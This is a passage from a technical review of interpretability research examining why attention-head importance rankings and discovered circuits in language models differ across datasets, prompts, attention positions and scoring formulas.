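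Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these heads. On MMLongBench, disabling the five highest-ranked heads reduced Qwen's accuracy from about 45.3 to 27.0, and disabling the top 30 reduced it to below 7. Disabling the lowest-ranked heads had little effect, less than disabling random ones.

The size of the difference may partly reflect how the heads were disabled. Setting a head's match scores to zero makes it attend equally to every position instead of removing its output. This changes a head that normally focuses on a few tokens much more than one that already spreads its attention widely. The heads with the highest scores tend to be the focused ones, so the intervention would disrupt them more. The test also used only one of the four datasets, so it can't show that the same heads are necessary on the other three.

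Another experiment tested the heads on MLVU, a video benchmark outside the original four. The researchers let 2.6% of the heads in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B attend to the whole input and restricted the rest to nearby tokens and a few at the start. Average performance fell only slightly, from 65.8 to 64.0. The heads therefore seem useful beyond the datasets used to identify them, but the experiment compared this setup with the full model, so it doesn't show that other heads would have done worse.

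### Separate circuits in Gemma

In contrast, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, found little overlap between the strongest heads for different tasks in Gemma-9B. The model had to distinguish correct examples from incorrect ones in three tasks:

- Grammar, with pairs such as "that actress" and "that actresses".
- Arithmetic, with equations whose answers were right or wrong.
- Word problems, such as how many apples Tim has left after eating two.

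They looked for a small set of heads such that switching off the whole set lowered performance and switching any ten back on restored part of the loss. They measured performance as the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the model's final-layer representation. This accuracy shows whether the representation separates correct from incorrect examples, not whether the model gives the right answer.

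Chowdhary and colleagues first removed blocks of five neighbouring layers and kept the quarter of layers where removal did the most damage. They then sampled random subsets of the heads in those layers and discarded the worst-performing subsets. They repeated this 20 times for each task and ranked the heads by how often they were selected.

The paper compares the sets of heads selected for each task at three thresholds. At the 50% threshold, which included many weakly contributing heads, the sets for grammar and arithmetic had a Jaccard index of about 0.20. At 75%, the index was about 0.09 for grammar and arithmetic and 0.10 for arithmetic and word problems. At 95%, which kept only the most frequently selected heads, the sets for any two tasks overlapped little. The paper concludes that each task has its own "super-heads", and that arithmetic in equations and in word problems doesn't rely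 on a single circuit.

The overlap expected by chance depends on what the thresholds mean. If they are percentiles of all the heads in the model, unrelated rankings would have overlap indices of about 0.33, 0.14 and 0.03. The observed overlaps would then be below chance at the two lower thresholds, which could happen if the search picked different layers for different tasks. If the percentiles cover only heads that the search selected at least once, chance overlap would be lower.

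There is also no measure of how much two searches on the same task overlap, which would show how much overlap to expect between tasks at most. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that the search found somewhat different heads from one trial to the next, and suggest that several different circuits may work equally well. Their definition makes this likely, because it requires that any ten heads in a set can stand in for the rest. If two searches on arithmetic share only some of their heads, low overlap between arithmetic and grammar needn't mean that the model handles the two tasks separately.

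The requirement for a circuit was also fairly loose. A set of ten heads only had to recover a quarter of the accuracy lost by removing the critical layers:

| Task | Full model | Critical layers removed | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

For word problems, the ten heads had to raise accuracy by only 0.05. Each trial used batches of 50 examples of each task. Even if that means 50 correct and 50 incorrect examples, or 100 in total, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 0.05, as large as the required improvement. Random variation could therefore determine which subsets passed.

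Repeating the search reduces this problem for heads that it selects in almost every trial. The paper reports such heads for grammar and arithmetic, but no dominant ones for word problems. The highest-ranked word-problem heads may therefore rank highly partly by chance, which would make them less likely to match those for arithmetic. The result for grammar and arithmetic is therefore better evidence that two tasks depend on different heads.

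### Does the score favour shared or separate heads?

Some scores make agreement between tasks more likely, while others almost guarantee disagreement. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds in *CASS*. They aimed to merge several fine-tuned copies of a model into one, with less interference between what each copy had learned, so they wanted to know which heads were especially active on each task.

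They first measured a head's raw contribution $A_{h,t}$, the average size of its output on task $t$. This was a poor way to tell tasks apart, because many heads were active on all of them. They replaced it with a selectivity score:

$$S_{h,t} = \frac{A_{h,t} - \mu_h}{\mu_h}$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average contribution over all tasks. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A score of 0.2 means the head's output is 20% larger on this task than on average.

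Li and colleagues ranked heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by their selectivity for coding, mathematics, safety and instruction following. The top 20% of heads overlapped little for many pairs of tasks and moderately for coding and mathematics. Coding and mathematics heads were concentrated in deeper layers, while safety heads appeared more often in shallower ones. They interpret these results as evidence that the tasks share some heads but not all.

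The invented numbers below show how the choice of score can decide the answer.

| Head | Contribution, task 1 | Contribution, task 2 | Selectivity, task 1 | Selectivity, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | 9.8 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| B | 8.9 | 9.1 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

By raw contribution, A and B are the top two heads on both tasks, and the two rankings have a Spearman coefficient of 0.8. By selectivity, the top two are C and A on task 1 and D and B on task 2, and the coefficient is −1. Both descriptions are correct, because the contributions of C and D change most between tasks in relative terms, but those of A and B are still the largest on both.

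This happens because a head's selectivity scores always add up to zero over the tasks, so no head can be selective for all of them. A head that contributes strongly and equally to every task scores zero on each. With raw scores, by contrast, if some heads produce larger outputs than others on any input, they will rank highly on every task.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose that a head's contribution is $A_{h,t} = a_h + d_{h,t}$, where $a_h$ is the same on every task and $d_{h,t}$ is an independent task-specific part. Let $V_a$ and $V_d$ be the variances of the two parts across heads, and $K$ the number of tasks. The correlation between two tasks is then

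$$r_{\text{raw}} = \frac{V_a}{V_a + V_d}, \qquad r_{\text{deviation}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The second formula applies after subtracting each head's average over the tasks. Calculating selectivity involves the same subtraction, followed by division by that average. If $V_a$ is nine times $V_d$, the raw correlation is 0.9. With four tasks, the correlation between deviations is −0.33, regardless of the size of the shared part. A low or negative correlation between selectivity scores therefore can't show that the tasks have no important heads in common.

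The scores for OPT-66B and Qwen3-VL are closer to raw scores. A head that affects the loss or attends to the right region on every task can rank highly on all of them, even if its effect is twice as large on some tasks as on others. The agreement between tasks is still meaningful, but individual heads can differ greatly from task to task even when the correlation is high.

Dividing by the average also means that small absolute changes produce large selectivity scores in heads with small outputs, like C and D. If the task averages come from few examples, some heads that appear specialised may just have noisy scores. One check would be to split a single task's data in half and treat the halves as two tasks, since any selectivity between them would be noise.

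Li and colleagues have some evidence that their selection finds useful parts of the model. In models fine-tuned for each task, they kept the fine-tuned weights only in the selected heads and feed-forward neurons (units in the model's other main type of layer) and restored the original weights elsewhere. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the result averaged 97.5% of the fully fine-tuned performance, compared with 76.8% for the original model. Since they selected heads and neurons together, this doesn't show how much the heads contributed.

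For the top 20% of heads, two unrelated rankings would have a Jaccard index of about 0.11. If selectivity scores are roughly normal and the tasks differ only through independent $d_{h,t}$, the correlation of −0.33 lowers this to about 0.04. The formula may therefore explain most of the low overlap in Qwen2.5. The moderate overlap between coding and mathematics is more informative, because those tasks share selective heads even though the formula reduces overlap.

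## How much do the prompt and the scoring method change the ranking?

Two datasets often differ in how their questions are posed as well as in their content, and researchers may also score the heads differently. Kadir and Sonntag varied these choices separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model with 1,152 heads. The type of question and the position at which they read the attention changed which heads ranked highest much more than the images did.

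### Two questions, three positions and two sets of images

Each input was a strip of six pictures, and a head's score was the attention it gave to one of them, the target. Kadir and Sonntag made three choices:

- The question. An ordinal question gives the target's place in the strip ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?"). A referring question describes something in it ("Find the truck.").
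- The position. They read the attention from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the tokens of the model's answer.
- The images. The strips contained either comic panels or photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

Together these give 12 combinations. Rankings from two halves of the same data share 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The median overlap fell to 84 when the images changed, 55 when the question changed and 49 when the position changed. Unrelated rankings would share about nine. Each ranking in these comparisons used 200 strips, so sampling noise explains very little of the differences.

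The question and the position interact strongly, which the medians don't show. The table separates comparisons that involve the last token from the rest. It leaves out the ordinal question read from the answer tokens, which wasn't part of this analysis.

| What changes | Where the attention is read | Shared heads out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Last token | 81–84 |
| Images | Question words | 84–91 |
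| Images | Answer | 78 |
| Question | Last token | 35–37 |
| Question | Question words | 73–79 |
| Position | Last token against question words or answer | 36–51 |
| Position | Question words against answer | 70–79 |

The median of 55 comes from four comparisons, none of which is close to 55. Changing the question replaced almost two-thirds of the top heads at the last token but only about a quarter at the question words, which is not much more than changing the images did. Most of the effect of position also comes from the last token.

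One possible explanation is that the model has to match words to pictures while reading either question, but needs different information when it is about to answer. The answer to the ordinal question is a description, while the answer to the referring question is an object's location. If this explanation is right, the low overlap at the last token is partly due to the change of task, and rewording a question without changing the task might have a smaller effect.

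It is also hard to say in general that changing the images matters less than changing the questions or positions, because these changes can't be measured in a common unit. Comics and photographs look very different, but both corpora used strips of six pictures and the same two kinds of question. Scanned documents or medical images could change the ranking more.

### Which of these heads does the model need?

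Since all 12 rankings measure only where heads attend, Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the model uses that attention. They stopped each set of 100 heads from attending to the image and asked the model a multiple-choice question about a photograph from ImageNet, a dataset they hadn't used to find the heads. The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer fell, after subtracting the change for an unrelated photograph.

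| Question | Position | Heads found on comics | Heads found on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Last token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Ordinal | Question words | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Ordinal | Answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Referring | Last token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Referring | Question words | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Referring | Answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |

Masking layer-matched random heads had an average effect within 0.004 of zero. Masking the two most effective sets did more damage than masking any of 250 random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. Masking sets chosen to cause general disruption, such as three whole layers or 400 random heads, had an effect of at most 0.025.

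Only these two sets passed a correction for testing 12 combinations. Kadir and Sonntag compared each of the others with just 20 random sets, which is too few for any result to pass. The sets found with the ordinal question at the question words beat all 20, and their failure to pass is not evidence that they have no effect.

A second experiment used a grid of four photographs and hid from the selected heads either the photograph that answered the question or another one. The results of the two conditions differed by 0.18 to 0.38, out of a possible 0.72, for all eight sets of heads found at the question words or the answer, and by at most 0.007 for the four sets found at the last token. This is good evidence that, in this model, where researchers read the attention affects whether they find heads the model relies on.

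When masking stopped the photographs' best set of heads from attending to the image at the words of the question and the answer options, the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.140. Masking the same heads only at the last token had no effect. The visual information therefore seems to enter through the earlier tokens, which would explain why a head can attend to the right picture from the last token without influencing the answer.

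The strength of this pattern varies by model. In a similar test on Qwen3.5-9B, heads found at the last token had an effect of 0.223, about the same as heads found elsewhere. In the other four models tested, last-token heads had an effect of at most 0.024.

The choice of images made little difference to these effects. The two best sets, one from comics and one from photographs, had 85 heads in common. The 15 heads found only on one corpus had no detectable effect, nor did random groups of 9 to 29 shared heads. The groups may be too small to test, so the result doesn't show that the corpus-specific heads are unimportant.

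Masking even the best sets of heads only lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model could usually get the necessary information through other heads.

### Steering gives a different answer

Masking tests whether the model needs the heads, while steering tests whether the heads can redirect its answer. To steer the model, Kadir and Sonntag forced each set of heads to attend to one photograph in a grid of four. They measured how much more likely the correct answer was when the heads attended to the right photograph than to a wrong one.

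None of the 12 sets was clearly better than layer-matched random heads. The most important set in the masking test scored 0.148, and its random counterparts averaged 0.147. Single random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a set with only one of them, as two earlier studies of visual heads did, could make almost any set look effective or useless.

The strength of the intervention seems to matter, though. The main test used an intervention so strong that it nearly eliminated attention to the rest of the image. In a pilot with a much weaker intervention, the two best sets of heads from the masking test scored 0.869 and 0.789, each higher than all five random sets tested with it. Five random sets are too few to establish the effect, but the pilot suggests that the strong intervention may have hidden a real difference between the heads.

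The full 12-way comparison covers only one model and two corpora, and all its rankings are based on attention patterns. Attention scores have very little sampling noise here, so the same experiment with causal scores could give lower overlaps throughout.

### Posing the same task with instructions or examples

The change from ordinal to referring questions also changed the task. The prompt's effect is easier to isolate by posing the same task twice, once with an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" and once with solved examples such as "Japan: Tokyo". Even the number of examples can matter, since adding one changed much of OPT-66B's ranking.

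In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) ranked heads under both kinds of prompt on about 50 simple tasks. They scored each head by activation patching. They averaged the head's output over prompts that conveyed the task, inserted that average into a run on an uninformative prompt, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

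When heads were ranked by their average effect over the tasks, the top 20 for each of the two kinds of prompt had seven heads in common in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, but only four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Chance would give less than one shared head, so the overlap is far more than chance, but most of the top heads still depended on how the prompt posed the task.

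The two rankings also used different uninformative prompts. The ranking based on examples used the same questions with the answers shuffled, which still showed that there was a task and what the answers looked like. The ranking based on instructions used random tokens, ordinary text or instructions for other tasks, and the first two give no sign of a task. A head that only detected that there was a task could therefore score highly for instructions but not for examples.

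The top heads didn't vary much among the three replacements for the instructions, or between short and long instructions, so the choice of baseline is less likely to explain most of the disagreement. However, none of the three replacements preserves as much of the original prompt as shuffled examples do. Noise could also contribute, since the top heads for instructions had smaller effects and the researchers ran each setting only once.

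The overlap of four heads out of 20 is the same in either direction, but the heads from one list can be much more useful for the other kind of prompt than the reverse. Davidson and colleagues selected heads with one kind of prompt, averaged their outputs on the other kind, and added the combined result to the model's internal state to make it perform the task. In most tests, accuracy fell less when they selected heads with instructions and recorded their outputs on example prompts than when they did the reverse.

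### A score on which the two prompts agree

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also compared instructions with examples and found much more agreement. They identified the words that each head's output most strongly promotes. For a task about capital cities, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted words such as "cities" under both kinds of prompt.

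A head counted for a prompt if at least one of its ten strongest words was on a prepared list of words describing the task. It entered the instruction set or the example set if it counted for at least 10% of the prompts of that kind. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of the selected heads were in both sets.

Copying from the prompt can't explain this agreement. An instruction may contain the word "city", but a list of countries and their capitals doesn't, so a head has to produce the word from the relationship between them.

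The low threshold makes agreement easier. A head counts as shared even if it promotes a task word on 90% of instruction prompts but only 12% of example prompts. Yang and colleagues also used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the 73% doesn't cover cases where one of the prompts failed.

The shared heads seem to have a similar function whether the prompt gives instructions or examples. When Yang and colleagues inserted the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", outputs from the two kinds of prompt had similar effects on accuracy. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect. The intervention recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other parts of the model must also be involved.

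Yang and colleagues' results differ from those of Davidson and colleagues largely because the two scores select different heads. Yang and colleagues report that their heads overlap little with the top 20 that the causal method found for prompts with examples. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the same model's heads can appear mostly shared or mostly separate across prompts, depending on the score.

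The heads in a stable set can still vary in how active they are. Yang and colleagues found that prompts with correct answers tended to activate more of these heads, and with larger outputs, than prompts with wrong answers. The ranking of heads by output size could therefore differ between two wordings of one task, even if both use the same heads.

### Three scores for retrieval heads

Researchers use at least three scores to identify retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced the original score in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer by repeating the needle.

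A head copies a token if the model is generating a token from the needle and the head's highest attention weight is on that same token in the text. If $K$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $G_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, its score is

$$\mathrm{needle}_h = \frac{|G_h \cap K|}{|K|}$$

averaged over many tests. A head that copies three of ten tokens scores 0.3. A head that attends to the right sentence but not to the exact word being generated scores nothing.

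Averaging over tokens also removes information about when a head is active. A score of 0.5 could come from a head that copies every other word or one that copies only the second half of each needle. Two heads with the same score might never be active together, so you can't tell from the ranking which heads are retrieving information at a given moment.

The query-focused score of Zhang and colleagues doesn't require copying. With $T_q$ for the tokens of the question and $a^h_{t,j}$ for the attention from question token $t$ to text token $j$, the attention to any passage $d$ is

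$$s_h(d) = \frac{1}{|T_q|}\sum_{t \in T_q}\ \sum_{j \in d} a^h_{t,j}$$

The query-focused score is simply $s_h(d^+)$, where $d^+$ is the passage that contains the answer. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, objected that a head can score highly while giving just as much attention to misleading passages. Their contrastive score compares the right passage with a set of wrong ones, $D^-$:

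$$\mathrm{contrastive}_h = \frac{\exp\big(s_h(d^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s_h(d^+)/\tau\big) + \sum_{d \in D^-}\exp\big(s_h(d)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ affects what the score measures. If $\tau$ is very low, a head scores close to 1 whenever the right passage gets the most attention, even by a small margin. If $\tau$ is very high, the ranking depends on how far attention to the right passage exceeds the average. Tran and colleagues chose 0.001 for two models and 0.1 for two others, and report that performance was stable over a broad range of values.

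The three scores can disagree completely about which head is best. Here are three heads with invented attention values, one wrong passage and a temperature of 0.1:

| Head | Attention to right passage | Attention to wrong passage | Needle score | Query-focused score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.2 | **0.30** | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.10 | **0.71** |
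| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | **0.9** | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Head A attends to both passages, head B attends only a little but distinguishes between them, and head C copies the answer once the model starts writing it. Each could reasonably be called a "retrieval head", so two published lists may overlap little just because the researchers were looking for different behaviour.

### Changing the formula on the same data

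Tran and colleagues applied the query-focused and contrastive scores to the same 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with one passage that answered it and 49 that looked relevant but didn't answer it. For each score, they used the attention of the top eight heads to reorder search results. The table shows the quality of the new order on a scale from 0 to 100, both as an average over 15 datasets and separately for one of them, Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions.

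| Model | Average, query-focused | Average, contrastive | Quora, query-focused | Quora, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.9 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.3 | 52.1 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.6 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 81.2 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 50.0 | 51.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 |

The detection data and the number of heads were the same, so these differences must come from which heads each score selected. The large gap on Quora makes sense because many of its wrong answers closely resemble the right one, and the contrastive score favors heads that can tell them apart. The results therefore don't show that the contrastive score's heads are better at retrieval in general.

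The heads also seem to be in different layers. Using the contrastive heads in Mistral and Llama, Tran and colleagues could remove the last half of the layers with almost no loss in performance. With the query-focused or needle heads, performance fell substantially after they removed more than 30–40% of the layers. At least some of those heads are therefore probably in later layers than the contrastive ones.

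Small changes to a scoring formula can matter even when the idea behind it stays the same. Tran and colleagues also tried dividing a head's attention to the right passage by its attention to the wrong ones. In Mistral, this worked almost as well as the contrastive score, with an average of 50.6, but in Qwen the average fell to 18.0. A ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero, so a head that barely attends to any passage can rank first. Using the difference instead of the ratio gave averages of 48.6 in Mistral and 49.8 in Qwen.

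### Changing the data under the same formula

Tran and colleagues also kept the contrastive score and ranked the heads again on biomedical questions, scientific claims, financial questions and fact-checking. Six or seven of the top eight heads stayed the same. In the three models they tested, changing the data changed the average search quality by at most 0.3 points, while replacing the contrastive score with the query-focused one on the original data changed it by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

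Sampling noise may explain some of the one or two heads that changed. In Llama, two independent samples of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions shared on average 7.3 of their top eight heads. The average was the same with samples of 600. The eighth- and ninth-ranked heads were nearly tied.

The paper offers a mathematical guarantee of stability, but it doesn't help with such close scores. If $H$ is the number of heads, $n$ the number of examples and $\Delta$ the true gap between the last selected head and the first excluded one, the sample identifies the correct top heads with a probability of at least

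$$1 - 2H\exp\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

The largest gap that Tran and colleagues report between the eighth and ninth heads is 0.006. With 1,024 heads, a 95% guarantee at that gap would require about 590,000 examples. At 1,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The measured overlap of 7.3 heads is much better evidence of stability.

When the scoring method was fixed, changing the dataset affected the ranking little more than drawing a new sample did. However, the datasets shared one task, finding the relevant passage, and Tran and colleagues used a standard prompt. The result might not extend to tasks that need a different kind of retrieval, such as combining facts from several passages.

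### Holding the prompt and the score fixed

Kadir and Sonntag also compared two existing methods for finding visual heads. One, called Gaze Heads, uses comics, ordinal questions and attention from the last token. The other uses photographs, referring questions and attention from the question words. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two methods' top 20 heads have only two in common. The difference in images could plausibly explain this.

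When Kadir and Sonntag applied the Gaze Heads method to photographs, 19 of its original 20 heads stayed the same, and the new list still shared only two heads with the other method's list. Reading the attention from the question words instead, with the same photographs and ordinal question, reduced the overlap with the original Gaze Heads list to seven and raised the overlap with the other list to ten. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the question and the position where the attention is read. The data can still matter, because the second method kept only 13 of its own 20 heads when applied to the strips of photographs.

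To find out whether a ranking depends on the dataset, researchers need to keep the prompt's wording, format and number of solved examples the same. They also need to fix the positions where they read attention or intervene, the type of altered input, the output measure and the scoring formula. If the score has a temperature, choosing it separately for each dataset would change the method along with the data.

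Some datasets can't share a prompt without losing part of what makes them different. A multiple-choice test, for example, becomes a different task without its answer options. Researchers can convert both datasets to each format where possible and compare rankings only within a format. If the overlap between datasets is high in one format and low in the other, the average would hide the interaction, as the median of 55 did for the visual heads.

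## Why does a head matter on one dataset and not on another?

The importance ranking of a model's heads can differ between two datasets even if both samples are large and the prompt format and score are fixed. The datasets may contain the same kinds of text in different proportions, or kinds of text that the model processes differently. Other heads may compensate for a removed head on one dataset but not on the other. A head may also do the same work on both datasets, but the output measure may be too close to its limit on one of them to show the effect.

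### The mix of inputs

Suppose we sort a dataset's inputs into types, such as texts that repeat a name and texts that don't. If $p_t$ is the share of inputs of type $t$, and $e_{h,t}$ is the average effect of head $h$ on them, the head's score on the whole dataset is

$$I_h = \sum_t p_t\, e_{h,t}$$

Suppose head A has an effect of 1 on texts that repeat a name and 0 on all others, while head B has an effect of 0.2 on every text. If half the texts in a dataset repeat a name, A's average effect is 0.5 and B's is 0.2. If only one text in twenty does, A's average drops to 0.05 and B's is still 0.2. As in the earlier two-input example, only the mix of texts has changed. A ranks above B when more than 20% of the texts repeat a name, and below B when fewer do.

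Attention heads seem specialised enough for their importance to vary between datasets. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output directly raises the model's raw score for the correct next token. It found that heads tend to have large direct effects on only a small share of tokens. If a head is useful on 2% of the tokens in one corpus and 4% in another, its average direct effect is roughly twice as large in the second.

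It may be worth sorting texts by how much they require the model to use earlier context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) estimates what each head would write from its average attention between pairs of tokens, and compares this with what the head actually wrote. The difference tended to be larger when the model had to rely more on information in the prompt. It doesn't measure the head's effect on the answer, so it could help sort the inputs but doesn't replace the causal score.

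If the mix is the cause, each head has the same effect on a given type in both datasets, and reweighting one dataset to match the other's proportions removes the disagreement. When the effects differ too, the change in a head's score between datasets 1 and 2 splits exactly into two parts:

$$I_{h,2} - I_{h,1} = \sum_t (p_{t,2} - p_{t,1})\,\bar e_{h,t} + \sum_t \bar p_t\,(e_{h,t,2} - e_{h,t,1})$$

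A bar denotes the average of the two datasets' values. Suppose the share of texts with repeated names falls from 50% to 5%, and head A's effect on them falls from 1 to 0.6. Its score then drops by 0.47, from 0.50 to 0.03. The smaller share of these texts accounts for 0.36 of the drop, and the head's weaker effect on them accounts for 0.11.

The accuracy of the split depends on how well the types are defined. If "repeated names" covers two kinds of sentence that the model processes differently, a change in their proportions will look like a change in the head's effect.

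A mixed dataset can also give a single result that combines several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports searches for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition problems, on questions about which object is in which box, and on an equal mixture of the two. The paper's faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference for the correct answer, and 0 if it does no better than no circuit.

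| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked on both tasks because it contained parts of both circuits. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. More came from the box circuit even though the two tasks supplied equal numbers of examples. One possible reason is that connections had larger effects on the box questions, since the average effect depends on the size of the effects as well as the share of each type of question.

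### Different circuits for different templates

Reweighting can't remove a disagreement if one dataset contains a form of input that the other lacks and the model processes that form differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence for this. It studies connections between components on the same three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used: subject–verb agreement, name completion and greater-than.

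They first wanted to reduce the sampling instability that Méloux and colleagues had found in EAP-IG. If $a^k$ is a connection's activation at step $k$ of the $K$ steps from the altered input to the original, and $g^k$ is the gradient of the output measure at that step, the EAP-IG score and the new one, called CEAP, are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

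Unlike EAP-IG, CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step, which matters when the activation moves unevenly.

In an example from the paper's proof, an activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3 again. The output responds one for one in the first and third stages but not in the second, so the true effect is 2/3. CEAP gives 2/3, but EAP-IG gives $5/3 \times 2/3 \approx 1.11$. EAP-IG therefore ranks this connection above another whose true effect is 1 and whose score is also 1. (The paper gives both EAP-IG scores as three times larger, which doesn't affect their order.)

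To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four subsamples of 1,000 examples from each task's dataset of about 10,000. They found a circuit on each subsample and compared all six pairs of circuits, keeping the templates separate. Across GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, CEAP's Jaccard indices were generally higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, but CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. The proof concerns the ordering of connections on a single pair of inputs, so it doesn't explain why the ordering should vary less between samples.

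To test the effect of templates, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 examples of one task in different templates and found a separate circuit for each example. In GPT-2 small, the agreement circuits formed two clear groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. They report that circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. For name completion in GPT-2 small, however, even circuits with 6,000 connections, about 20% of the total, didn't meet the paper's usual standard of faithfulness.

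They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. The agreement results are less discouraging. The dataset has 30 templates, counting singular and plural versions separately, but the circuits fell into two main groups, so a small number of mechanisms could cover many templates.

The templates also differ in how far the next verb is from the noun it must agree with, which could matter especially for attention heads. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", that noun is near the start, so heads have to carry its number (singular or plural) to the end. In "The teachers the parents", the noun is the last word, so its number is already where the model needs it. A head that carries number between words could be essential for the first sentence and unnecessary for the second.

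Wu and colleagues compared the circuits for two examples of these forms, which had 712 and 754 connections but a Jaccard index of only 0.13. On the "teachers" example, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the incorrect form. The difference was 0.072 with the example's own circuit and −0.224 with the circuit from the "senators" example. Wu and colleagues interpret the negative value as the "senators" circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction.

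A negative value doesn't by itself show a reversal. The method fixes everything outside the circuit at its value on the altered prompt, where the model would normally prefer the other verb form, so a circuit that did nothing would also give a negative value. To show a reversal, the value would have to be lower than the model's preference on the altered prompt, and the published comparison doesn't include that preference.

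They also tested whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, use fewer separate circuits. On two coding tasks, these models still used different circuits for different templates. In the ordinary models used for comparison, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 to 0.42, which means they shared more than half of their connections. Each circuit contained about 5% of all connections, so the index expected by chance is about 0.03. Circuits can therefore depend on the template and still share many connections.

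### Do different circuits mean different heads?

The connections between heads can change even if the heads stay the same. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the signals that determine where heads attend during name completion, varying both the order of the names and the wording of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided cleanly by name order, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by wording.

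In GPT-2, head 9.9 copies the correct name to the output whether that name comes first or second, but it receives different signals in each case. If the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. If it comes first, the model uses more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive.

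Head 9.9 could therefore stay near the top of the ranking while the heads that feed it change rank. Franco and colleagues count two circuits as different if the same components communicate through different signals, so a large distance between circuits doesn't imply a large change in the head ranking.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored whole heads and feed-forward blocks and found much more consistency. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of components, then measured what share of these were selected for at least half of the examples. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% across five models and six tasks. When components had to be selected for every example, the mean share was 38.5%.

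These figures are weaker evidence about heads than they seem, because feed-forward blocks take up much of the list. In the two Gemma-2 models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 such blocks, and its top 10% contains about 23 components. If nearly all of those components are feed-forward blocks, the lists for any two examples will be similar even if the important heads differ.

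A better way to identify a different computation is to test whether a circuit found on one form of input works on another. Rai and colleagues did this with 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant, to within the estimated noise. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. For example, a circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

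Overlap alone would have predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did.

If the relevant types aren't known in advance, researchers can score each example separately and group examples with similar scores, as Rai and colleagues propose. Clustering can divide almost any dataset into groups, so these groups need the same test of transfer on new examples.

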